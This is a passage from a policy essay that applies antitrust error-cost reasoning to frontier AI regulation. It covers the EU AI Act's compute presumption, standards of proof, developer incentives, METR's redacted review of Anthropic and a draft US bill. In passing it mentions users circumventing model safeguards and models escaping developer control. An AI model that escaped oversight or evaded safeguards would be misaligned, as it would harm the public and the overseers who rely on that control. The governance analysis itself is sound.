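- The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The guidelines are not legally binding but will guide enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), the Commission's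 AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models. Article 52 requires a public list of systemic-risk models but doesn't require the Commission to publish providers' arguments, so outsiders may struggle to learn how often providers contest the presumption and how often they succeed.

This presumption resembles the one for mergers. Training compute, like market share, is a measurable sign of something officials can't yet observe, and the company holds most of the evidence that could show the sign is misleading. The main difference is that a merger is unlawful if the companies fail to rebut the presumption, whereas a developer that fails to rebut this one can keep selling its model but takes on more duties. A false conviction therefore does fairly little harm, so a threshold that catches many harmless models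 can still make sense.

Because a false conviction does little harm, the Commission's refusal to count safeguards when classifying models is also easier to justify. Some models in the class will be harmless only because their safeguards work. If those safeguards could take a model out of the class, the provider would no longer have the same duty to maintain them.

The definition of high-impact capabilities is harder to defend on error-cost grounds, because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals rather than on what the model can do. Suppose the most advanced models of 2026 can help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. A new model with the same ability in 2028 might be well behind the frontier, and its provider could argue that it does not belong in the class. The comparison makes some sense, since restricting a model prevents less harm when attackers can already use a better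 one. But if the better models are available only to vetted users, the weaker one could be the most dangerous model an attacker can get.

### Designation of individual models

The Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It could do this for a general-purpose model that makes up for less training by reasoning at length before it answers. But the power covers only general-purpose models, so a specialised system such as the protein-design model ESM3 may not qualify. Designation can therefore prevent only some of the false acquittals that a compute threshold produces.

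Designation is also slower than the presumption. A designated model's provider takes on duties only when the Commission informs it of the decision, while the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities takes them on as soon as the model meets that condition. The Commission also has to work through a list of criteria that includes the model's size, test results and number of users. The Act doesn't specify how much weight to give each one, so Easterbrook's complaint about the rule of reason applies here too. The Commission could meet part of the objection by announcing which findings would normally lead to designation, such as a finding that the model can complete a simulated attack that no widely available model can.

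### Approval before release

Under an approval scheme, such as the one in *Certified Safe*, a developer may not release a high-risk model until a regulator agrees. Approval combines a presumption against release with a compulsory wait. The United States applies a milder version to large mergers. The firms must notify the authorities and usually wait 30 days before completing the deal.

Delay is often the largest cost of case-by-case review, because it applies to every model reviewed. Suppose a review takes three months and, as in the earlier example of a harmless model, each month's delay costs the public $100 million. Delaying 100 models would then cost $30 billion. If five of them are dangerous, making developers wait is better than allowing release during the review only if each dangerous model would do more than $6 billion of harm in those three months. A model that helps with biological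 attacks could do that much harm, as could one whose weights the developer plans to publish, since a later decision to restrict it would come too late. For a hosted model with moderate cyber risks, the regulator could allow release during the review and order changes afterwards.

Drug regulation, a common model for approval schemes, may be a poor guide to AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and that a drug seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it reaches the market. An AI system can become more dangerous at any time, for example when users discover a way around its safeguards or the developer connects it to new tools. A single approval before release would miss these changes.

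### Safe harbours from liability

Legislators can also change the liability rules that apply after harm has occurred. A victim who sues an AI developer for negligence normally has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and neither side knows in advance what a court will consider reasonable. That uncertainty can lead to false convictions, where careful developers have to pay damages, and to chilling, where developers avoid useful work for fear of liability.

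Herbosch's *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026) describes two American bills on AI liability. California's SB 813 proposed safety standards for AI and would let certification serve as evidence of reasonable care. The federal RISE Act proposed to protect developers from civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their models, if the developers meet certain transparency and documentation requirements.

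Dean Ball has proposed a broader arrangement in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that chose to join would be immune from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. In one variation, the immunity would cover only incidents that caused less than a set amount of damage, such as $500 million. Above that limit, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise.

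The rebuttable presumption has a clear advantage over immunity when losses are large. Suppose a developer passes its annual audit in January, learns in March that its safeguards have a serious flaw, and doesn't fix it until June. A victim of an attack in May would have to show gross negligence under immunity, but under the presumption could win by showing that a careful developer would have acted sooner. A careful developer would still benefit from certification, because a victim without such evidence would lose.

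Both versions depend on the quality of the certifier. A firm in a European antitrust safe harbour can't choose who calculates its market share, but an AI developer could choose the least demanding private certifier. The commission could revoke that certifier's licence, but officials might hesitate because this would remove protection from every developer it had certified, including the careful ones.

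Liability also has little effect on risks of damage greater than the developer's worth. A company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, even if its model does $100 billion of damage. For such risks, a safe harbour can supplement restrictions before release, but it can't replace them.

### Rules for companies instead of models

Any rule, whatever its form, needs a trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base it on the developer's size rather than a feature of the model. For example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to spend that much in the current year.

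Some argue that training compute is becoming a poor trigger for regulation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also getting harder to define. Legislators would have to decide whether to count failed training runs, or the compute used by one model to generate training data for another, and developers could exploit whichever definition legislators chose.

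A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would discourage developers from looking for them. They add that some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from spies, for example, or run hundreds of small models together as one powerful system.

Companies might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing their research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, because banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and because evasion would be obvious with so few companies working at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a rule for the largest companies will miss many of the models that matter. They concede that they have no very good answer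 to it.

A spending threshold and a compute threshold produce different errors, so a legislator could combine them depending on how burdensome the duty is. A light duty such as reporting could apply to developers that meet *either* threshold. This would miss fewer dangerous models, and the extra false convictions would do little harm. A heavier duty could apply only to developers that meet *both*, which would spare more harmless ones. The legislator would then need a separate rule for specialised models from small companies, which might meet neither threshold.

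### Documentation duties

Herbosch argues that debates about AI regulation exaggerate the conflict between safety and innovation. A few narrow duties, such as documenting how a model performs and making clear who is accountable for it, could bring large benefits with little burden. Herbosch compares this to the Pareto principle, which holds that a small share of causes often produces most of the effects. Duties that restrict what developers may build are more burdensome, so legislators should use them only where existing law has a gap.

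The argument comes from a study of liability and discrimination law. In both fields, people harmed by an AI system struggle to prove their case because the developer has the information they need. Records would help them and help a careful developer defend itself. For frontier models, Herbosch favours the general-purpose provisions of the EU's AI Act and similar laws in California and New York, because they keep regulators informed about advancing capabilities without greatly limiting what developers can do.

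The error-cost framework supports documentation duties even when their effect is small. Suppose that keeping and submitting records costs $2 million per model and that, if a model is dangerous, the records add one percentage point to the chance that someone will prevent $10 billion of harm. That increase is worth $100 million, so the duty pays for itself if more than 2 per cent of models are dangerous. But if nobody does anything else, at least 99 per cent of the added risk from a dangerous model remains, so a duty that is well worth its cost can still be a poor substitute for a restriction.

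Herbosch's case is weaker for catastrophic risks than for ordinary lawsuits. Records help a rejected job applicant win compensation, but after a biological attack they would mostly help prevent another. Herbosch also bases the claim that costs would be low on legal analysis rather than data on what companies spend. If developers had to record test results but didn't have to run tests, they would have a reason to avoid looking for danger, which is the same problem Ball and Ramakrishnan see in capability triggers. A legislator who adopts Herbosch's approach should therefore specify a minimum set of tests and give an official the power to act on the results.

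### An illustrative sequence for AI

Easterbrook's filters can't simply be transferred to AI. The second depends on a firm bearing the losses from its own mistakes, but most victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack have no dealings with the developer. Under the fourth, survival in the market counts as evidence of benefit, although a model may be both popular and dangerous. The fifth fails because a rival developer gains from a restriction whether or not the model is harmful, so its complaint is weak evidence either way. Asking simple questions before difficult ones is still useful. The following sequence is only an illustration.

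1. *Is the model covered?* It is covered if the developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, if training exceeded a compute threshold, or if the model specialises in a hazardous field such as virus design. Other models face no further questions.
2. *Does it have a legitimate use?* If the developer built it only for attacks, the regulator bans it.
3. *Does it give attackers more than they already have?* If tests show that it adds nothing important to the models they can already get, the developer files the results and may release it.
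4. *Is a limited restriction worth its cost?* If so, the restriction applies unless the developer shows that it is unnecessary.
5. *Could more evidence change the decision?* Only then does the regulator hold a full review.

Suppose a company that spends $3 billion a year on AI wants to offer a new general-purpose model through its own servers. The model is covered and has many legitimate uses. It completes a simulated network attack in 18 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 of 30 for the best publicly available model, so the analysis moves to the fourth question.

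Officials estimate a 10 per cent chance that releasing a model without restrictions would lead to cyberattacks causing $20 billion of harm. Limiting access to vetted defenders for three months would cost the public $300 million and prevent 60 per cent of that harm, for an expected net benefit of $900 million. Keeping the model off the market for a year would cost $1.5 billion and prevent 80 per cent, for an expected net benefit of $100 million. The regulator should choose the limited release.

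Three months of limited access is the right choice for any probability of danger between 2.5 and 30 per cent. Below this range the regulator should allow unrestricted release, and above it the year-long ban is better. If experts put the probability between 5 and 20 per cent, a full review could refine the estimate but would be unlikely to change the decision. If their range ran from 1 to 40 per cent, the review might be worthwhile, and it could take place during the three months.

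The first, third and fourth questions can each lead to unrestricted release. If each wrongly let through 10 per cent of the dangerous models that reached it, 27 per cent would be released without a full review. With five such questions, the figure would be 41 per cent. Even with good tests, the third question could let through a series of small improvements one at a time if regulators always compared a new model with the latest one on sale. The tenth model could then be released despite being far more dangerous than the first. Regulators can avoid this by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as the best model available when the rule took effect.

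## Deciding who must prove what, and how strongly

Someone must answer the questions in a legal rule with evidence, and the law must set how much evidence is enough. For a decision about a single model, the threshold of 1/(1 + R) is itself a standard of proof. For example, if a regulator should restrict a model once its probability of danger passes 9 per cent, the standard of proof is 9 per cent.

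### Standards of proof as cost ratios

The formula also works backwards, so any standard of proof implies a view about which error is worse, even if the people who set it never compared the two.

| Probability of danger required | Implied R | Relative cost of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 91 per cent | 0.1 | A false conviction costs ten times as much |
| 75 per cent | 0.33 | A false conviction costs three times as much |
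| 50 per cent | 1 | The errors cost the same |
| 25 per cent | 3 | A false acquittal costs three times as much |
| 9 per cent | 10 | A false acquittal costs ten times as much |

The top row matches the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence before ending a parent's rights over a child, and lawyers often put that standard at a probability of around 75 per cent. In most civil cases, a claim need only be more likely true than not. Courts rarely give a final judgment on a lower standard of proof.

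Judges have reasons to resist a 9 per cent threshold. If a court restricts models that each have a 9 per cent chance of being harmful, about ten in every eleven will be harmless, so the judge would be telling most developers that they were probably right and had lost anyway. Courts normally use a verdict to state what they believe to be true, and they can't do that with a finding at 9 per cent. Judges may also be unable to tell a 9 per cent chance from a 3 per cent one, yet that difference decides the case when R is 10.

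Courts are more willing to act on a low probability when the order is limited. In 1986 Posner, by then a federal judge, used the same comparison in an opinion on preliminary injunctions, which are orders that last until a trial. A judge applying it grants the injunction if the claimant's chance of winning, multiplied by the harm of refusing the order, exceeds the chance of losing multiplied by the harm of granting it. A colleague dissented, objecting to reducing the law to a formula. American police can also search a house on "probable cause", which doesn't require a probability above 50 per cent. A court might therefore approve three months of limited release on evidence too weak to support a permanent ban.

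A presumption can achieve a similar result by changing what the court has to find. A statute could require the court to decide whether a model can carry out a particular simulated attack, instead of whether it is dangerous. Suppose 20 per cent of models with this ability are dangerous, compared with 1 per cent of models without it. If a judge thinks a model is just over 50 per cent likely to have the ability, it is about 10.5 per cent likely to be dangerous, which is close to the threshold for an R of 10. The judge applies the usual civil standard, and the legislature has already made the awkward decision about low probabilities.

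Moving the burden of proof to the developer doesn't have this effect by itself. A developer who must show only that a model is more likely than not to be harmless can still release one with a 40 per cent chance of being dangerous. To match an R of 10, the developer would have to show a 91 per cent chance that the model is harmless.

### Kaplow on deterrence and chilling

So far the standard of proof has depended only on the model under review. Kaplow (2012) argues in *Burden of Proof* that it should depend on how the law affects everyone who might face a case. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also chills more beneficial ones. The best standard balances these two effects, and Kaplow finds that it depends on almost entirely different factors from the more-likely-than-not rule.

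The invented figures below show how far the two approaches can differ. In this example, a law fines developers that release models without adequate safeguards. One hundred developers are tempted to skip the safeguards, and 1,000 others are considering careful, useful releases.

| | Higher standard of proof | Lower standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fine after a careless release | 50 per cent | 80 per cent |
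| Chance of a fine after a careful release | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Careless releases | 40 | 15 |
| Careful releases | 990 | 930 |
| Careless developers fined | 20 | 12 |
| Careful developers fined | 20 | 93 |

The lower standard prevents 25 careless releases, but it also prevents 60 useful ones. If the fines only move money from developers to the government, the lower standard is better whenever a careless release does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a useful release does good. Even then, it looks indefensible in court, because 93 of its 105 fines fall on careful developers.

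This comparison must include the chilled releases. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, reports strikingly different results from earlier models in which people decided only whether to commit a harmful act. In a formal version of the argument, Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, finds that the best burden also depends on whether officials watch for harmful acts, investigate an act that has already come to light, or audit a random selection. A legislator might therefore need different standards for fines after a cyberattack and after a routine audit of test records.

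Kaplow's argument about deterrence applies most directly to fines, which can't undo a release. An order keeping a model off the market prevents harm directly, so the probability that this particular model is dangerous still matters. Kaplow analyses the regulation of future conduct separately from penalties for past acts. When deciding whether to restrict a model before release, the regulator can start with the 1/(1 + R) threshold and then ask how the standard would change the models developers build.

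### Wright and Mungan's theorem

In antitrust, Easterbrook's view that a false conviction does more harm than a false acquittal leads to a demanding standard of proof. Wright and Mungan (2021), in *The Easterbrook Theorem*, start from this premise and ask how strong the evidence in a monopolisation trial should be. Unlike Kaplow, they take firms' behaviour as fixed.

Their model resembles Kaivanto's. The court condemns every firm whose evidence exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more harmful firms, but with diminishing returns, because weaker evidence is worse at separating harmful firms from harmless ones. The best cut-off is again the point where the likelihood ratio equals the number of harmless firms per harmful firm, multiplied by the cost of a false conviction relative to that of a false acquittal.

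Wright and Mungan compare this with "more likely than not", which scholars interpret in two ways. Under what might be called the likelihood version, a court condemns a firm if harmful firms produce such evidence more often than harmless ones do, so any ratio above 1 is enough. Under the probability version, the court also considers how common harmful firms are. If there are four harmless firms for each harmful one, the ratio must exceed 4.

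Under the theorem, the best standard is stricter than both the probability version and the likelihood version if false convictions are worse than false acquittals and at least half of all defendants are harmless. For example, if there are four harmless firms for each harmful one and false convictions are twice as bad, the evidence should have a likelihood ratio of at least 8, which corresponds to a 67 per cent probability of harm. If most defendants are harmful, the best standard is still stricter than the probability version, but it is stricter than the likelihood version only if false convictions are bad enough to outweigh the larger number of harmful firms.

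The proof is short and sound, so the dispute is about the premise. Wright and Mungan concede that direct evidence on the cost of each error is scarce. Besides Easterbrook's point about self-correction, they argue that a bad precedent deters conduct in many markets, while a wrongly tolerated practice usually affects only one. They also cite estimates that Uber's main service gave American customers $6.76 billion in value beyond what they paid in 2015, and that search engines are worth about $17,500 a year to the median user. But those figures measure the value of the whole product, and most antitrust rulings would change how a company runs a service, not abolish it, so a mistaken ruling would usually cost much less.

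For AI, the same formula can give the opposite result. If 95 per cent of models are harmless and R is 10, the best likelihood ratio is 1.9. That is stricter than the likelihood version, which requires 1, but much more lenient than the probability version, which requires 19. The best standard is more lenient than both only if R exceeds 19. A legislator who writes "more likely than not" into an AI statute should therefore specify which version applies.

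### How developers would respond

Developers will adjust to whatever standard the law sets. If a duty begins at 10^26 training operations, a developer planning to use 10 per cent more has a reason to stay just below that threshold. The smaller model may be almost as dangerous, and the regulator will know less about it. If duties increased in several small steps, developers would gain less by staying below any one step.

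A developer may also decide not to test. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a restriction that costs the developer $500 million. The expected cost of testing is then $105 million. If the law allows untested models, the developer saves that amount by not testing. If the law restricts untested models, skipping the test costs $500 million, so the developer will test. The presumption for untested models therefore affects how many test results the regulator sees.

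Those results may be selective. The test in the earlier example of 100 models catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time. If runs were independent, a developer who ran it five times and submitted only the best result would get a dangerous model through 41 per cent of the time. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to register tests in advance and submit every result. A developer who expects its internal messages to become evidence may also write less down. Courts can partly remedy this by inferring that missing evidence would have hurt the party that controlled it.

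Legislators want developers to spend more on safety, but too many false convictions can discourage it. A developer's incentive to be careful depends on how much care reduces its chance of a penalty. Suppose the penalty is $100 million, and a court imposes it on 90 per cent of careless developers and 10 per cent of careful ones. Being careful then saves $80 million on average, so a safety programme costing $50 million is worthwhile. Now suppose the court accepts weaker evidence and penalises 98 per cent of careless developers and 60 per cent of careful ones. Being careful now saves only $38 million on average, so the developer drops the programme, even though the court penalises careless developers more often.

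Developers have the most incentive to be careful when the cut-off is a likelihood ratio of 1. If the court accepts weaker evidence than that, it adds more penalties for careful developers than for careless ones. But when 5 per cent of models are dangerous and R exceeds 19, the calculation for a single model puts the cut-off below 1. The regulator can still reward safety by varying the length or severity of the restriction, for example by limiting a well-protected model for one month and a poorly protected one for a year.

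### Making developers prove safety

A developer knows how it trained a model, has its internal test results and can run new tests. A regulator has to ask for all of this and may not know what to ask for. Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it a reason to produce the evidence. It also makes a refusal informative, because a developer with reassuring results would normally want to show them.

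The objection to requiring proof of safety is that nobody can prove a general-purpose model is safe. It has too many possible uses to test them all, and testing may not reveal its worst behaviour. The requirement would therefore amount to a ban, even though no legislature had voted for one.

Whether this happens depends on what the developer has to prove. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a safeguard fails in fewer than one in 100 attacks takes about 300 attempts without a failure, and showing fewer than one in a million takes about 3 million. Either result covers only the kinds of attack the testers tried, but a developer can at least produce it. A statute could list such claims instead of requiring proof of "safety".

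The required probability also matters. In the example of 100 models, a model that passes the test has a 99.4 per cent chance of being harmless. A developer whose model passes could therefore meet a 99 per cent standard, but a 99.9 per cent standard would keep every model off the market whatever its result. Before setting a standard, a legislature should check whether the best available evidence could satisfy it. If it could not, but R is high enough to justify the standard anyway, the legislature should debate the rule as a ban.

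Developers' arguments can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger of AI automating AI research. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Since a flawed survey doesn't make a model dangerous, a regulator that received such a report could ask for better evidence and impose a light restriction in the meantime.

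### METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published a study that shows how unequal access to evidence can be. Anthropic had given METR extensive internal data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to White (2026), writing for Anthropic, METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and estimated that most of the increase came from AI's contribution to research. Anthropic broadly agreed.

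The public can't check how METR reached those conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Much of that material had more than one plausible interpretation, so an outsider who saw it might have reached a different view.

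How a company summarizes its evidence can matter when a figure is near a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

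Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. White refused on 4 December but accepted that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

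A regulator trying to prove that a particular model is dangerous would face the same problem METR faced in studying the pace of research. If the government bore the burden of proof and had only the public record, it would probably lose, even if the undisclosed evidence was strong. It would need either the power to demand documents or a rule requiring the developer to produce them. Antitrust courts protect trade secrets by restricting who may see them, and an AI regulator could do the same.

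Anthropic's redactions are weak evidence that it was hiding something dangerous, because the worry about helping competitors is plausible and the company let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion. Refusing to show the material to a regulator bound to secrecy would be harder to explain. The law could allow an adverse inference from such a refusal without penalising a developer for keeping secrets from its rivals.

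An unredacted evaluator's report isn't necessarily better evidence than a redacted one. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review and did neither. But they worked only from the company's internal report, without the wider access METR had in November. If developers can redact whatever they like, the evaluators with the most access may be able to publish the smallest share of what they see.

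### Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would put the burden of proof on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

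The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for a blocking order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm the order would do to the developer, users and the public.

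How much proof this requires depends on what a court thinks the government must prove. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $20 billion of damage, and blocking a harmless model costs $2 billion. R, the ratio of these losses, is 10, so the error-cost calculation clearly favours blocking. A judge who required proof that the attack was more likely than not would refuse to block the model, but one who required proof only that a serious *risk* of the attack more likely than not existed could block it, because a 40 per cent chance is a serious risk. Congress could remove this ambiguity by stating how large the risk must be.

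The word "imminent" is also a problem. If making a biological weapon with a model's help would take a year of laboratory work, the harm may not be imminent when the developer publishes the weights. By the time it is, an order will come too late to recall the weights. Requiring imminence makes more sense for a hosted model, which the developer can withdraw later.

Another critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, whom Hashim quotes, points out that the draft tells the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of failing to block it. In error-cost terms, the judge would weigh the harm from false convictions but not from false acquittals. The draft partly accounts for the second harm by requiring the government to first show a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. But it doesn't tell the judge to treat a risk of $100 billion in damage differently from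 a risk of $1 billion.

One argument for an independent court is that an official who could block models alone might do so for political reasons. Hashim attributes the draft partly to Anthropic's experience as a target of the executive branch. Judicial review reduces politically motivated false convictions, but a judge who must decide every technical question afresh may make more errors of other kinds. Easterbrook wanted simple presumptions because judges know less about an industry than the parties do.

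The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July with five cosponsors, including Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the Act's main duties as risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with requirements that vary by developer size. These duties produce evidence before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous.

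Both bills rely on outside evaluators, but Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft, unlike the FRONTIER Act, sets no standards or licensing requirements for them. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. This would help with unequal access to evidence, but only if the evaluator had looked hard enough to find the risk.

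Both bills would also override state laws on frontier AI. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft would set a demanding test for federal action while removing other ways to stop a model. But Hashim considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research.

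Anthropic has promised to change its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the draft did not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). According to Hashim, Cimino also called the wording on state laws "not precise enough". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

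Congress could keep the court but require less proof for a short restriction than for a long one. Suppose that holding back a harmless model costs $100 million a month. If the model is dangerous, a one-month hold prevents $5 billion of harm and a one-year hold prevents $10 billion, after subtracting the benefits lost. The one-month hold is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above 2 per cent, but extending it to a year is worthwhile only if that probability is above 18 per cent. An evaluator's warning could be enough to justify the first month. During that month, the developer would have to give the court its test records in confidence, and the government would then have to use them to justify any extension.

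## Checking the analysis for a bias towards underenforcement

The numbers in an error-cost calculation often come from people who already want more regulation or less. Critics have long complained that the framework leads antitrust authorities to underenforce, meaning they enforce less than would minimise the total of error and administrative costs. Some critics blame the assumptions lawyers and economists put into it. Others think the framework would favour inaction even if the assumptions were sound. A regulator can replace a bad assumption, but a flaw in the method would distort every result, even with good data.

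### Doubtful assumptions about courts and rivals

Baker argues that antitrust conservatives reach permissive conclusions because they assume that enforcement goes wrong more often, and does more harm, than it really does. Decision theory can also support more enforcement. Baker's example is Kaplow, who used it to argue that the law against price-fixing should cover rivals who keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Part of Baker's criticism of the conservatives' assumptions concerns self-correcting markets and the long lives of cartels, and the rest concerns courts and enforcement agencies.

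Firms can work around bad precedents, and courts or Congress can overturn them, which weakens the common conservative claim that a bad precedent outlasts a monopoly. The usual example is the 1911 ban on minimum resale prices, which survived for 96 years. But in 1919 the Supreme Court let manufacturers announce a price and stop supplying dealers who undercut it, so a firm with good lawyers could get much of what the ban forbade. The Court overruled *Schwinn*, its 1967 ruling against territorial limits on dealers, after ten years, and lower courts had resisted it in the meantime. One count found that Congress overrode 275 Supreme Court decisions between 1967 and 2011, although this covers every field of law and another method would give a lower figure.

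Permissive mistakes can also last. For about a decade, appeals courts tolerated deals in which the maker of a branded drug paid a rival to drop a patent challenge and delay a cheaper generic. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) estimated that such deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year. The Supreme Court rejected the lenient approach only in 2013.

Another assumption is that unsuccessful companies manipulate enforcement to hurt better ones. Easterbrook wanted courts to treat lawsuits by competitors "with the utmost suspicion". Baker sees no reason why a struggling company should have more influence over an agency than the large firm it accuses, and thinks officials can discount a rival's evidence just as they discount the defendant's. Rivals may also notice exclusion before anyone else. Baker also argues that if rivals controlled the courts, judges would not have been so lenient about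 the drug deals. But this leniency shows only that complainants sometimes lose. In *Antitrust Error*, Devlin and Jacobs (2010) take a middle position. They are very suspicious of private plaintiffs but would trust the FTC and the Justice Department more, because the agencies have expertise and bring fewer mistaken cases.

Baker also disputes the claim that courts cannot distinguish harmful exclusion from vigorous competition. He points out that price-fixing can also have benefits, yet the same sceptics are content to let courts punish it. This objection is weaker than his others, because courts don't have to separate good cartels from bad ones if almost all cartels do harm.

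Baker is more convincing in arguing that unreliable judges wouldn't by themselves justify permissive rules. A ban would be as clear to firms as the broad safe harbours that some conservatives favour for their clarity. The same reasoning applies to unreliable AI tests. In the earlier example of 100 models, a regulator with a worthless test should allow them all only if R is below 19, so doubts about testing can't justify a permissive rule without some estimate of R.

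The choice of what to measure can bias the result. Easterbrook's filters tested whether output had fallen, but Baker points out that Easterbrook looked at the accused firms' output instead of the whole industry's. A firm that drives out its rivals can sell more while the industry sells less.

### The number and size of the errors

Devlin and Jacobs agree with Easterbrook that antitrust is unusually prone to error. They imagine a trial in which one expert estimates the harm from a practice at $12,000,000.00 and the other estimates its benefits at $12,000,000.50. The jury would have to find for the defendant, but nobody could be confident that the verdict was right. But Devlin and Jacobs reject the idea that such uncertainty justifies one permissive rule for nearly all conduct. They argue that courts have treated every false conviction as equally likely and equally costly without testing either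 assumption.

They add that the total cost of each kind of error matters more than the cost of a single error. Suppose a false acquittal costs one unit and a false conviction costs three, but courts make ten false acquittals for each false conviction. The false acquittals then cost more in total. This doesn't prove that courts should be stricter, though. A stricter rule that prevented two of the false acquittals but added one false conviction would save two units and cost three. A regulator needs to know how many errors of each kind a change in the rule would add or remove, and the existing totals don't show that.

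Devlin and Jacobs also object to treating the whole value of a banned practice as lost, since a firm will usually turn to the next-best alternative. When a court blocks a merger, for example, the firms may try to grow by cutting prices and end up with the same economies of scale. Easterbrook had also measured a practice's benefit against the next-best alternative, so the objection applies mainly to people who repeat his conclusion without this qualification.

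Markets also do not always correct mistakes faster than courts. American courts found that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its Windows monopoly and imposed remedies, yet Devlin and Jacobs, writing years later, still saw no effective challenger. They ask why we should expect competition to recover unaided in every other case if it had not recovered in this one with a court's help.

A standard of proof can build in a preference for false acquittals. In a 2008 report, the Justice Department proposed, as a general test, that the law should leave a dominant firm's conduct alone unless the harm was substantially disproportionate to the benefits. If that meant harm twice as large as the benefits, a practice with $190 million of harm and $100 million of benefits would be lawful, although it would leave society $90 million worse off. The FTC objected that the test favoured dominant firms, and the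 Justice Department withdrew the report in 2009 after a change of administration. Such a margin might be defensible when the estimates are poor, but a regulator who has already used a low R to reflect the danger of false convictions should not add the margin as well.

An assumption that holds in one setting may also fail in another. Devlin and Jacobs cite David Lewis, a former head of South Africa's Competition Tribunal, who argued that the American belief that monopolies are short-lived did not fit South African history. A regulator should be equally careful about applying a figure from one kind of AI risk to another. For instance, it can't estimate how quickly companies could contain a disease from how quickly they repair software.

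### Hovenkamp on why the approach survived

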